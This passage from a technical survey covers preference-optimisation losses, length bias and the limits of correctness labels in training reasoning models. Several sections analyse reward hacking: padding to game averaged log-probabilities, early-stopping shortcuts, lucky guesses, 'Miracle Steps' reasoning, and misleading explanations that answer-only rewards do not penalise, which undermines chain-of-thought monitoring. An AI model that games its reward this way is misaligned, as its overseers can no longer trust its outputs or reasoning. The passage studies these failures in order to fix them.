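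They prove that both types can happen with only three possible responses. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. One response is rare, and its label is wrong 27% of the time, as Bradley-Terry predicts for a reward gap of 1. In their Type I example, DPO, IPO and SimPO each have at least a 9.9% chance of ending with an expected reward more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy. This holds for every $\beta$, and for any number of comparisons because the rare response stays rare as the dataset grows. In the Type II example, the model starts out as the best policy, and training lowers its expected reward by more than 0.1 with at least the same probability. These results don't depend on infinite rewards, unlike the argument that assumes labels are certain.

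Their remedy for Type I is a loss called POWER:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{POWER}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\ell_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\ell_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|} + \frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right]\right) - \eta\beta\, \frac{\ell_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|}$$

This is close to SimPO with an averaged NLL term of weight $\eta\beta$, except that a small length adjustment replaces the fixed margin. For a correct solution of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 200, the adjustment is 0.005, compared with a difference of 0.1 in their average log-probabilities in the earlier example. The adjustment is practically zero for long solutions, so the NLL term has to provide most of the protection. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER finds the best policy in their Type I example if the NLL term is strong enough. POWER fails in the Type II example, as do the other methods and DPO with an NLL term.

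The full method, POWER-DL, adds dynamic labels to address Type II. Each label starts at 1, meaning that the chosen response certainly wins, and gradually moves towards the policy's current estimate, $\sigma(\text{margin})$. The gradient depends on the difference between the label and this estimate, so training on a pair stops when they are equal. Margins for frequent pairs have time to grow before the label reaches the estimate, but those for rare pairs stay close to their initial values.

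In the simplified setting that Rashidinejad and Tian analyse, dynamic labels also give the margin a finite stopping point when a pair's original label is always the same. If the label and the margin move equally fast from a margin of 0, they meet at a margin of 0.40. If the margin moves 10 times as fast as the label, they meet at 1.63, and if it moves 100 times as fast, they meet at 3.36. Dynamic labels therefore address the argument from certain labels differently from IPO, because the limit they set depends on how much data supports the pair.

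The experiments used Llama 3 8B, in its base and instruction-tuned versions, with chat preferences from HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. POWER-DL beat DPO by 4.5 to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2 after length correction, and the dynamic labels accounted for about 2 to 4 points of POWER-DL's score. Adding only an NLL term to DPO lowered the win rate in three of the four settings. Rashidinejad and Tian also measured how the same training changed accuracy on GSM8K, in percentage points:

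| | DPO | SimPO | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, HelpSteer2 | −4.6 | −13.7 | −0.6 |
| Instruction-tuned, HelpSteer2 | +1.1 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Base model, UltraFeedback | +5.5 | −4.5 | +7.1 |
| Instruction-tuned, UltraFeedback | +0.4 | −2.9 | +0.9 |

POWER-DL avoided nearly all of SimPO's losses, but on the instruction-tuned models its results were within half a point of DPO's. DPO's results depend heavily on the details of the experiment. In Meng and colleagues' work, DPO lowered the instruction-tuned Llama's score on the same benchmark by 19 points, although the training prompts also came from UltraFeedback.

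The method's theory fits correctness labels less well. It assumes that labelling errors are random and occur because two rewards are close, but a checker that mislabels a solution makes the same mistake every time. A frequent pair can therefore be just as wrong as a rare one, and dynamic labels would let the policy learn the error.

### Evidence from reasoning tasks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from summarisation and chat tasks. Rafailov and colleagues, Çağatan and Akgün, and Rashidinejad and Tian do not plot accuracy against KL divergence for a model trained on correctness labels, so it is unclear whether the fitted law holds for such a model or where its accuracy would peak.

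Two results from 2025 and 2026 suggest over-optimisation. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy slipped after the first round of Rao and colleagues' DPO-R1, and Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO runs with a fixed reference collapsed into very short solutions. In both cases, training went on too long, but the suspected causes differ, and neither result establishes a relationship with distance.

A direct measurement would be fairly simple. Researchers could train on right and wrong solutions with several values of $\beta$, and record both the KL divergence and the accuracy on held-out problems at each checkpoint. They would also have a useful baseline. To raise the success rate on a problem from $p$ to $q$, a policy has to move by at least

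$$\mathrm{KL}_{\min} = q \log \frac{q}{p} + (1-q) \log \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Raising accuracy from 30% to 90% requires a KL divergence of only 0.79. If a trained model reaches 90% at a divergence of 20, nearly all of that divergence comes from changes other than the gain in accuracy.

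## Length: useful reasoning, padding and truncation

Length is one of the easiest of these other changes to measure, but it is hard to interpret. Responses may grow because a problem needs more steps, because the judge that labels the pairs favours longer responses, or because of how the loss adds up log-probabilities, and each explanation needs a separate test.

Researchers can test whether extra tokens improve a model's answers by running it with several token limits and grading its answers at each one. If accuracy keeps rising with the limit, the model is making use of the extra tokens. Researchers should compare two models at the same limit, since one may be more accurate only because it writes more. But an unfinished solution counts as wrong, so a limit also favours a model that finishes sooner.

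Padding is mainly a problem when a person or a language model judges quality, because it doesn't directly help when a checker checks only the final answer. Evaluators can test for padding by comparing responses of similar length or by correcting the scores for length, as AlpacaEval 2 does. If a model's raw win rate is far above its corrected one, the model is probably winning partly by writing more.

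Researchers can test for an artefact of the loss by changing only how the loss treats length, while keeping the data, labels and starting model fixed. Meng and colleagues did this with SimPO.

### SimPO without length normalisation

Without length normalisation, the loss compares summed log-probabilities. As the earlier comparison of losses showed, it then makes its largest updates on pairs whose chosen response is longer. Suppose the rejected response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.6, for a total of −60. A chosen response of 200 tokens matches that total only if its tokens average −0.3, which means a typical token probability of 0.74 instead of 0.55. To rank such pairs correctly, training has to make the tokens of long responses more predictable.

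The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |

Removing length normalisation lowered SimPO's length-controlled win rate by 10 to 13 points, putting it well below DPO's. The raw win rate also fell, from 20.8% to 13.2% on the base model, so the resulting repetitive text did worse even with a judge that tends to favour long answers.

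Meng and colleagues also measured how closely a response's average log-probability per token tracks its length on held-out data. The rank correlation was 0.82 without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, which was close to the value before training. This correlation describes how a model scores existing text, and DPO and SimPO wrote answers of similar length despite the difference. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, DPO's answers averaged 1,837 characters and SimPO's 1,825, compared with 1,899 before training.

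### Exploiting the average

Dividing a response's log-probability by its length removes one bias but allows predictable padding to raise the reward. For example, a 100-token response might have an average log-probability of −0.6 per token. Adding 100 predictable tokens that average −0.1, such as a restatement of the question, lowers the total from −60 to −70 but raises the average to −0.35. With $\beta = 2$, SimPO's implicit reward rises from −1.2 to −0.7, although the response contains nothing new. DPO's reward would hardly change if the added tokens were equally probable under the reference model.

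In ordinary SimPO training, this doesn't cause padded responses to be labelled as preferred, because a judge or a checker assigns the labels. It would be a problem if developers used SimPO's own reward to choose between new responses.

In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) describe the opposite exploit, in which a model could lower the score of a rejected response by ending it early, without learning what is wrong with it. For example, cutting the predictable half of a padded response might lower its average log-probability per token from −0.35 to −0.6. They conjecture that average uncertainty per token falls as length increases for at least some coherent responses, and call the resulting exploit the URSLA shortcut (for "Uncertainty Reduction with Sequence Length Assertion").

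Their direct evidence is a chart in which longer responses in UltraFeedback have lower average uncertainty under two base models. The chart compares different responses, so it doesn't show what happens when a model cuts one short. Training can't shorten the rejected responses in the data because their text is fixed, but it can raise the probability of the end-of-sequence (EOS) token at points where a rejected response continues. If that probability rose from almost zero to 5% at every position, the response's average log-probability would fall by about 0.05. This helps only if the probability rises more in poor responses than in good ones. The loss also lowers the probability of the EOS token at the end of the rejected response, which encourages the model to keep writing. The shortcut is possible, but it is not clear how often it occurs.

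REFA counters it with a penalty on stopping early. Its loss compares a set of good responses with a set of poor ones. If $s(y)$ is SimPO's implicit reward, and $S_{\text{good}}$ and $S_{\text{poor}}$ are the sums of $e^{s(y)}$ over the two sets, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REFA}} = \log\left(1 + \gamma\, \frac{S_{\text{poor}}}{S_{\text{good}}}\right) + \lambda \sum_{y} P_\theta(\text{EOS at } |y|)\, \max(0,\, L - |y|)$$

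where $L$ is the length of the longest response to the prompt. With one good and one poor response, the first part equals $-\log \sigma(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \log \gamma)$, which is SimPO's loss with a margin of $\log \gamma$. The second part penalises the model for stopping where a response stops, and the penalty is larger for shorter responses. It covers good responses as well as poor ones, so it encourages longer output in general. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, average length rose with $\lambda$, and a moderate value gave the best balance of length and quality.

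REFA scored higher than SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 after length correction, with 22.8% against 21.5% on the base Mistral and 25.6% against 22.0% on the base Llama 3 8B. REFA also trains on more than two responses per prompt, so the stopping penalty may account for only part of the gain. On the instruction-tuned Llama, REFA scored 49.7% and SimPO 44.7%, but REFA's labels came from a newer reward model. SimPO had reached 53.7% when Meng and colleagues switched to a stronger reward model.

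### A price per token

Park and colleagues address verbosity in DPO by charging for length directly. They subtract $\alpha |y|$ from the reward in the KL-penalised objective and repeat DPO's derivation, which gives the loss for length-regularised DPO, or R-DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

The length term has the right sign even though it lowers the loss when the chosen response is longer, because a lower loss also means a smaller update. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair starts training with a gradient weight of 0.27 if its chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. Both pairs would start at 0.5 under plain DPO.

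Park and colleagues tested the loss on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with GPT-4 as the judge. At equal average length, R-DPO improved the win rate by nearly 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries. This comparison was between R-DPO with a small $\beta$ and plain DPO with $\beta = 0.5$, which kept answers short by keeping the model close to the reference. At the same $\beta$, the length penalty made answers much shorter. The win rate rose slightly on dialogues and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was significant.

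In Meng and colleagues' later comparison on larger models, R-DPO's length-corrected win rate was within 2.3 points of DPO's in all four settings.

Park and colleagues also investigated why a length difference of about 5% in the dialogue data led to answers twice as long. The implicit reward depended little on length for the dataset's own responses, but length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in reward for responses the trained models wrote. A check on held-out pairs from the same dataset would therefore have missed most of the bias.

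On the dialogues, plain DPO almost doubled answer length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked then, while length and KL divergence kept growing. With the length penalty, R-DPO improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate, answers about half as long and less than 40% of plain DPO's KL divergence. However, the same penalty did not prevent over-optimisation in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments on summaries.

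A fixed penalty per token is riskier for reasoning. Suppose a correct solution earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the penalty $\alpha$ is 0.01 per token. If the correct solution is 200 tokens longer, its length penalty is larger by 2, so the wrong solution gets the higher penalised reward.

### Length over several rounds

Iteration can amplify a small preference for length, because each round learns from responses that the previous round has already made longer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, using OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The first round used existing responses from a public dataset. In the next two, the model wrote two responses to each prompt and a reward model chose the better one. One version of the training included R-DPO's length term, with $\alpha = 0.02$, from the second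 round on. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.

| | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 |
| Round 1 | 29.4% | 30.5% | 2,058 |
| Round 2, with penalty | 42.1% | 41.7% | 1,938 |
| Round 3, with penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |
| Round 3, without penalty | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 |

After three rounds without the penalty, the answers were about four times as long as at the start. They won more raw comparisons than the penalised answers but fewer after correction for length, so some of the extra text may have been padding.

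The model also became worse at mathematics. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 72.0% to 73.7% in the first round, then fell to 66.4% and 65.8% in the next two. The fall began when Liu and colleagues introduced the penalty, but the model also started learning from its own responses at that point. They give no GSM8K score for the version without a penalty, so we can't tell which change caused the fall.

Training on self-written responses may also contribute to the length problem. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, trained an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B with one round of DPO, using the same small ranking model to label every pair. Mistral's answers averaged 2,198 characters when it was trained on its own responses, 35% more than the 1,623 when it was trained on responses from other models.

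The model's own responses were much more alike. The average log-probability per token differed by only 0.003 between chosen and rejected responses, compared with 0.787 for responses from other models. Shen and colleagues suggest that such similar responses are hard for a reward model to rank, and that DPO is then too sensitive to small differences between them. They do not test this explanation separately, but length could easily be one of the few differences a reward model can still detect.

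They also compared several losses over repeated rounds on Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model. SimPO's scores rose quickly, but its responses became much longer than those of the other methods. SimPO's length normalisation stops the loss from favouring long responses, but the preference labels can still favour them. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, say SimPO's output can be terse, so the loss alone does not determine whether responses grow longer or shorter.

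Shen and colleagues' own loss, AIPO, increases the weight of the reference model's preference in DPO and adds an NLL term. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the policy's log-probability for the chosen response minus its log-probability for the rejected one, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AIPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta - (1+\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{ref}}]\big) - \lambda\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

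In the running example, the reference model's log-probability is 36 higher for the 100-token solution than for the 200-token one. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the pair starts a round with a gradient weight of 0.54 if the shorter solution is the chosen one and 0.46 if the longer one is. Longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities, so AIPO acts partly as a mild length penalty, but it also responds to differences in probability unrelated to length.

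After several rounds of AIPO, Llama 3 8B had a length-corrected win rate of 46.2%, and its answers averaged 1,977 characters, 4% more than before training. Gemma 2 9B's answers grew by 26%, from 1,571 to 1,986 characters. Shen and colleagues selected the round with the best score on Arena-Hard, which does not correct for length, so their choice may have favoured longer answers.

REFA's results also suggest that responses grew longer over three rounds. On Llama 3 8B, the raw win rate exceeded the length-corrected one by 1.3 points after the first round and by 8.1 points after the third.

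All these iterative experiments used reward models. With correctness labels, solutions can instead collapse to very short lengths, as they did in the online DPO runs by Lanchantin and colleagues.

### The length bias in GRPO

GRPO's original loss also treats solutions differently according to their length. Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *SIRI*, give the loss with a factor of $1/|y_i|$ for each solution. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the first update after sampling moves the weights along

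$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $G$ is the number of solutions in the group and $A_i$ is the advantage of each one. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning update in which the advantage has been divided by the solution's length.

In the earlier group with 2 right solutions out of 8, each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Each token then has a weight of −0.00058 in a wrong solution of 1,000 tokens, but only −0.000058 in one of 10,000 tokens, so training discourages the long solution much less. Among right solutions, training favours the short ones. The loss can therefore make wrong solutions longer even when the extra tokens don't improve accuracy.

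Dr. GRPO removes this division, as Lanchantin and colleagues did in their runs. The average length of solutions stayed about the same in those runs, but they did not report lengths with the division in place, so the result doesn't show how large its effect is. A direct test would train the same model with and without the division, then compare the lengths of right and wrong solutions to the same problems. Comparing solutions to different problems would be misleading because hard problems tend to produce solutions that are longer and more often wrong.

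### Training reasoning models to write less

Models trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers often write far more than they need to. In one example from *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model from early 2025, used 5,465 tokens on an easy question. Researchers call this overthinking, and some use preference pairs to reduce it.

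Hong and colleagues had the model write 16 solutions to every problem in a mathematics set and sorted each problem's solutions by length. Accuracy was roughly constant among the shortest solutions and lower among the longest. Problem difficulty can't explain this difference, since every problem had one solution at each position in the ranking. But the difference doesn't prove that extra tokens cause errors, because a model that hasn't found a convincing answer keeps checking and trying again, so its failed attempts tend to be long.

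They then kept only the problems that the model had solved in all 16 attempts. The shortest solution became the chosen response and the longest became the rejected one. Both were right, so the pair could teach only a preference about length or about something that goes with it. Their loss, Length Controlled Preference Optimization (LCPO), is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LCPO}} = -\lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

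where $p$ is the typical token probability from ORPO. This is ORPO's preference term without its supervised term, which Hong and colleagues argue gets in the way of learning a preference for short solutions. The table compares several losses on the 7-billion-parameter model.

| | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.2% | 4,223 | 88.1% | 558 |
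| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.0% | 3,467 | 85.0% | 419 |
| DPO | 90.4% | 2,601 | 88.0% | 464 |
| SimPO | 89.6% | 2,885 | 86.1% | 518 |
| ORPO | 90.0% | 2,908 | 85.4% | 467 |
| LCPO | 92.0% | 1,813 | 89.8% | 483 |

LCPO cut the length of MATH500 solutions by 57%, compared with 38% for DPO and 32% for SimPO. It needed only 50 updates and about 400 pairs, while the other methods trained for 350 updates. The three methods' accuracies on MATH500 are too close to rank, since each score has a sampling error of more than a point.

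The choice of problems mattered as much as the loss. Training on problems that the model sometimes failed shortened its responses on MATH500 by 42%, and training on problems it always failed shortened them by 26%. Every chosen solution to the always-failed problems was wrong, yet MATH500 accuracy stayed at 92.0%, so these pairs evidently affected the length of the model's responses but not their correctness.

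### Accuracy on hard problems

Shorter solutions are more likely to omit necessary steps on hard problems. Hong and colleagues tested this on AIME24 and OlympiadBench and compared LCPO with L1-Max, a model trained by reinforcement learning to stay within a token limit given in the prompt. They averaged accuracy on AIME24 over 16 solutions per problem.

| | AIME24 accuracy | AIME24 tokens | OlympiadBench accuracy | OlympiadBench tokens |
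|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 29.2% | 16,355 | 44.7% | 11,715 |
| 1.5B, LCPO | 29.6% | 8,810 | 44.8% | 4,921 |
| 7B, before training | 51.5% | 13,411 | 56.8% | 8,789 |
| 7B, LCPO | 51.0% | 6,502 | 55.8% | 4,040 |
| 7B, L1-Max | 25.0% | 3,560 | 54.3% | 2,510 |

LCPO roughly halved token use on both tests, and accuracy stayed within about a point. L1-Max shortened AIME24 solutions by almost three quarters and lost more than half of its accuracy there, but it lost only 2.5 points on OlympiadBench. This suggests that about half of the tokens on AIME24 were unnecessary and that many of the rest were useful. L1-Max was also trained differently from LCPO, so the shorter length may not explain the whole loss.

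LCPO was more likely to reduce accuracy outside mathematics. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 34.7% to 31.8% as its responses shrank by half. The larger model's accuracy fell only slightly, from 61.9% to 61.6%.

Results for SimPO are less consistent. According to Hong and colleagues, two earlier methods, OverThink and DAST, use its loss to shorten reasoning. In the results Wen and colleagues list for the 7-billion-parameter model, OverThink reduced the average length on AIME24 by 15%, while accuracy barely changed, from 53.5% to 53.1%. DAST, which considers a problem's difficulty when ranking solutions, reduced length by 26%, but accuracy fell to 45.6%.

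Hong and colleagues report almost the reverse for DAST on the same base model: it lengthened AIME24 responses by 15% and kept accuracy within a point. The two evaluations presumably used versions of DAST with different training data or settings, so they can't show whether SimPO's loss is safe for this purpose. *ChainPrune* reports that reasoning declined with such pairs under both DPO and SimPO, which is another reason for caution.

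### Alternating compression and expansion

SIRI, a method by Wen and colleagues, changes the token limit during reinforcement learning instead of using preference pairs. It trains with GRPO on 40,000 mathematics problems and gives a reward of 1 only if the correct answer appears within the limit. The limit falls gradually from 16,384 tokens to 8,192 and rises again over a cycle of 640 steps. Lowering the limit is meant to remove redundant text, and raising it is meant to give the model room to explore longer solutions.

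The compression phase has a drawback for problems that need more than 8,192 tokens. If no solution in the group finishes correctly within the limit, the model learns nothing from that problem. If a short solution succeeds, any correct solution that exceeds the limit counts as wrong.

The table shows results after three cycles. The comparison model was trained on the same problems with similar changes to GRPO, but with only one compression stage followed by one expansion stage.

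| | AIME24 accuracy | AIME24 tokens | AIME25 accuracy | AIME25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 28.2% | 12,333 | 21.5% | 12,264 |
| 1.5B, one compression and expansion | 42.8% | 10,453 | 30.9% | 10,352 |
| 1.5B, SIRI, compressed | 40.4% | 7,093 | 29.6% | 6,509 |
| 1.5B, SIRI, expanded | 43.6% | 10,049 | 32.2% | 9,739 |
| 7B, before training | 53.5% | 10,306 | 38.3% | 11,114 |
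| 7B, one compression and expansion | 57.6% | 9,983 | 40.8% | 10,705 |
| 7B, SIRI, compressed | 56.1% | 6,122 | 41.5% | 6,386 |
| 7B, SIRI, expanded | 57.1% | 8,585 | 45.4% | 9,106 |

The compressed models show the clearest benefit. They used 32 to 40% fewer tokens while staying within 2.4 points of the comparison models, and the larger one did slightly better on AIME25. The expanded models were only slightly more accurate, except on AIME25, where the larger one led by 4.6 points. Each test has only 30 problems, so even that lead amounts to between one and two problems.

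Most of the improvement over the starting models seems to come from reinforcement learning on checked answers, since the comparison models improved too. Finishing more solutions within the token limit probably explains little of it. Wen and colleagues stopped every solution at 16,384 tokens in their tests, which could have lowered the starting models' scores because their solutions are long. But Hong and colleagues evidently allowed longer solutions, since those from the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model averaged 16,355 tokens on AIME24, and they measured its accuracy as only one point higher than Wen and colleagues did.

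## What a correctness label can reward by mistake

A reward model may favour a response for its length or style, but a program that compares the final answer with a stored one ignores both. A model trained against this check can still hack it, because unsound reasoning can reach the right answer, people may want more from a response than the answer, and the checker can make mistakes.

### Lucky guesses

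Multiple-choice questions make it easy to be right without sound reasoning. Suppose a model works out the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random. It gets 40% + 60% × ¼ = 55% of the questions right, and 15/55, or 27%, of those right answers are lucky guesses.

Lucky guesses can make up an even larger share of the chosen responses in preference pairs. If the model works out the same 40% of the questions every time, it never gets them wrong, so they yield no pairs. All the pairs then come from questions it guesses, and every chosen response is a lucky guess. If it instead has a 40% chance of working out each question, 27% of the right answers available for pairing are lucky guesses.

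Training can still improve reasoning despite this noise, because pairs of a sound solution and a guess favour better reasoning, and their effect adds up over many questions. Pairs of a lucky guess and an unlucky one teach the model little except which option to pick on that question, since their reasoning is equally poor on average. But training also reinforces lucky guesses, because the optimal policy raises the probability of every solution with a correct answer by the same factor. In the second case, a model that reached 100% on its training questions would therefore have sound reasoning for only 73% of them.

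Pang and colleagues noticed this problem with ARC and concluded from their 8.9-point gain on ARC-Challenge that Iterative RPO seems robust to it. The gain is evidence because random guesses on new questions are right a quarter of the time however long a model has trained. If the model guessed at random whenever it couldn't work out an answer, the share of test questions it worked out rose from about 70% to 82%. But on that assumption, only about 10% of its right answers at the start were lucky guesses, so this was a milder test than the 27% example. They also didn't check the reasoning itself, and the model may partly have learned to rule out implausible options.

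### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Open-ended questions leave less room for guessing, but models still reach right answers through faulty steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) looked for such steps in solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered, in numbered steps, 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements.

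Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. Most of these errors did not undermine the answer. Eight were in side explorations or were repaired later, seven were in additional claims, and seven were calculation errors too small to change the result. Only two solutions (1.3%) lacked a valid argument for the answer. In one, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that the frequency falls, but gave a fall in amplitude as the reason. The actual cause is the mute's added mass.

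With only two such cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 4.6%. The reviewers also knew the right answers, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found much higher rates of flawed reasoning among right answers to 32 mathematics problems. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary problems, because the researchers chose problems that a small model had solved only through faulty reasoning.

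The small model's flawed solutions fell into six types. Some generalised from a few cases, some made unproven assumptions, some ignored conditions such as not dividing by zero, and some contained errors that didn't affect the answer. Others relied on numerical coincidence, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In the last type, called Miracle Steps, the right result appeared after a derivation that didn't lead to it.

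Miracle Steps may come from the model remembering answers it saw during pre-training. When Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for the other types. This fits the memory explanation but doesn't prove it.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that right answers were more often reached through flawed reasoning on harder problems. People checked solutions by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models, ignoring minor errors that didn't affect the answer. Sampling more solutions and selecting the best did not solve the problem of flawed reasoning. In iterative training, easy problems stop yielding preference pairs, which leaves the harder ones, where flawed solutions are most common.

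Mang and colleagues tested whether rewarding the reasoning as well as the final answer helps. They trained Qwen3 4B by reinforcement learning, once with a reward for the final answer and once with a score from 0 to 10 for the whole solution. A small reward model gave that score by following a rubric that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for each problem.

Given up to 1,024 attempts at each AIME24 problem, the model trained on answers alone found at least one right answer to 57.9% of the problems, but a right answer with sound reasoning to only 26.7%. With rubric rewards, the share solved with sound reasoning rose to 62.6%. Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, while errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were more detailed.

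The experiment suggests that answer-only rewards leave a lot of bad reasoning uncorrected. But Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the reward model, and judged the final solutions. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the knowledge of Gemini, a stronger model, although human checks found that its judgements were fairly accurate and did not favour the rubric-trained model.

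### When the answer is not enough

A solution in which two errors cancel out is as useful as a sound one to someone who only needs the final answer. A student also needs correct steps, and a mathematical proof may have no final answer to check. Yeadon and colleagues also point to proposals to monitor AI systems by reading their chains of thought, but rewarding only the final answer doesn't penalise misleading explanations.

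Flawed reasoning can also matter to someone who only wants answers. A model that gets one problem right by recalling the answer, or through a coincidence in the problem's numbers, can't rely on the same shortcut for the next.

### Checker errors

Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers but often reject right ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on solutions by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using GPT-4o's judgements as the standard. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average they rejected 14% of right answers, and 22% on a more difficult dataset. They also rejected more right answers from stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers.

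In most examples, the checker rejects a correct answer because it is written differently from the stored one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a checker rejects 0.028672 because the stored answer is the equal fraction 448/15625. *TinyV* (2025) gives an example where the only difference is that one interval ends in ∞ and the other in +∞.

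Using a language model as the checker doesn't necessarily help. On 500 MATH problems, the rule-based checker in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 81 and accepted 168. Rule-based checkers also vary in quality. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that two of them made more errors of both kinds than the alternatives.

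The reference answer can be wrong too. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically unsound.

Wrongly rejected answers become a bigger problem as a model improves. If it solves a problem with probability $p$, and the checker rejects a share $r$ of its right answers, the share of right solutions among those labelled wrong is

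$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)}$$

With $r = 14\%$, 12% of the rejected responses would be correct for a problem the model solves half the time, and 56% for one it solves 90% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the checker rejects right answers at random, but its errors usually depend on the answer's format. If it accepts fractions but rejects equivalent decimals, the pairs teach the model to write fractions. That does little harm to the model's reasoning, but it can raise measured accuracy without improving the reasoning. If the model always writes decimals, the checker rejects every answer and the problem yields no pairs.

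A wrong stored answer does more damage because it can reverse the labels, so that solutions with the same wrong answer become the chosen responses and correct solutions become the rejected ones. On GSM8K, Iterative RPO also adds the human-written solution to the chosen responses, so a faulty human solution could produce reversed pairs even if the model never makes that mistake.

### Step-level preference pairs

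One remedy for flawed reasoning is step-level pairs like Lin's, which compare two continuations of the same partly written solution. In the pencil example, "6 × 24 = 134, and 134 − 90 = 54" is labelled correct because its final answer is right. In a step-level pair that starts from "6 × 24 =", 144 can be preferred to 134, whatever the final answer.

Labelling the steps takes the most compute, because Lin's method samples several continuations from each one. Sampling 8 continuations from each step of a 20-step solution would produce 160 partial solutions, which is as much text as 80 complete ones if they average half the full length. By comparison, Iterative RPO samples 30 solutions in total for each GSM8K problem. The labels also still depend on the continuations' final answers, so on a four-option question, a continuation that guesses at random after a useless step is marked correct 25%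 of the time.

A stronger model can judge the steps directly, but this is expensive too. Mang and colleagues estimate that scoring 10 solutions of 20 steps would take about 200 calls to Gemini per problem, while their method needs one call to write a rubric. Because of the cost, they did not run the direct version.

Even people find it hard to agree on where a solution first goes wrong. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% on which step contained the first one. Automatic judges also have difficulty. When Mang and colleagues tested ways of detecting flawed solutions with right answers, a reward model that scores individual steps had an F1 score of 0.38, against 0.69 for the rubric-based model. F1 combines the share of flagged solutions that are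 flawed with the share of flawed solutions that the method flags, and a perfect score is 1.

Finer labels may be worth the extra work when the reasoning itself matters. The evidence that they improve final answers is weaker, since adding step-level pairs to Lin's whole-solution pairs raised GSM8K accuracy by only 0.7 points.

### Labels without an answer key

Many problems have no stored answer, so *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses agreement among a model's own solutions instead. The method, ScPO, relies on the assumption that sound solutions tend to reach the same answer, while errors lead to many different ones.

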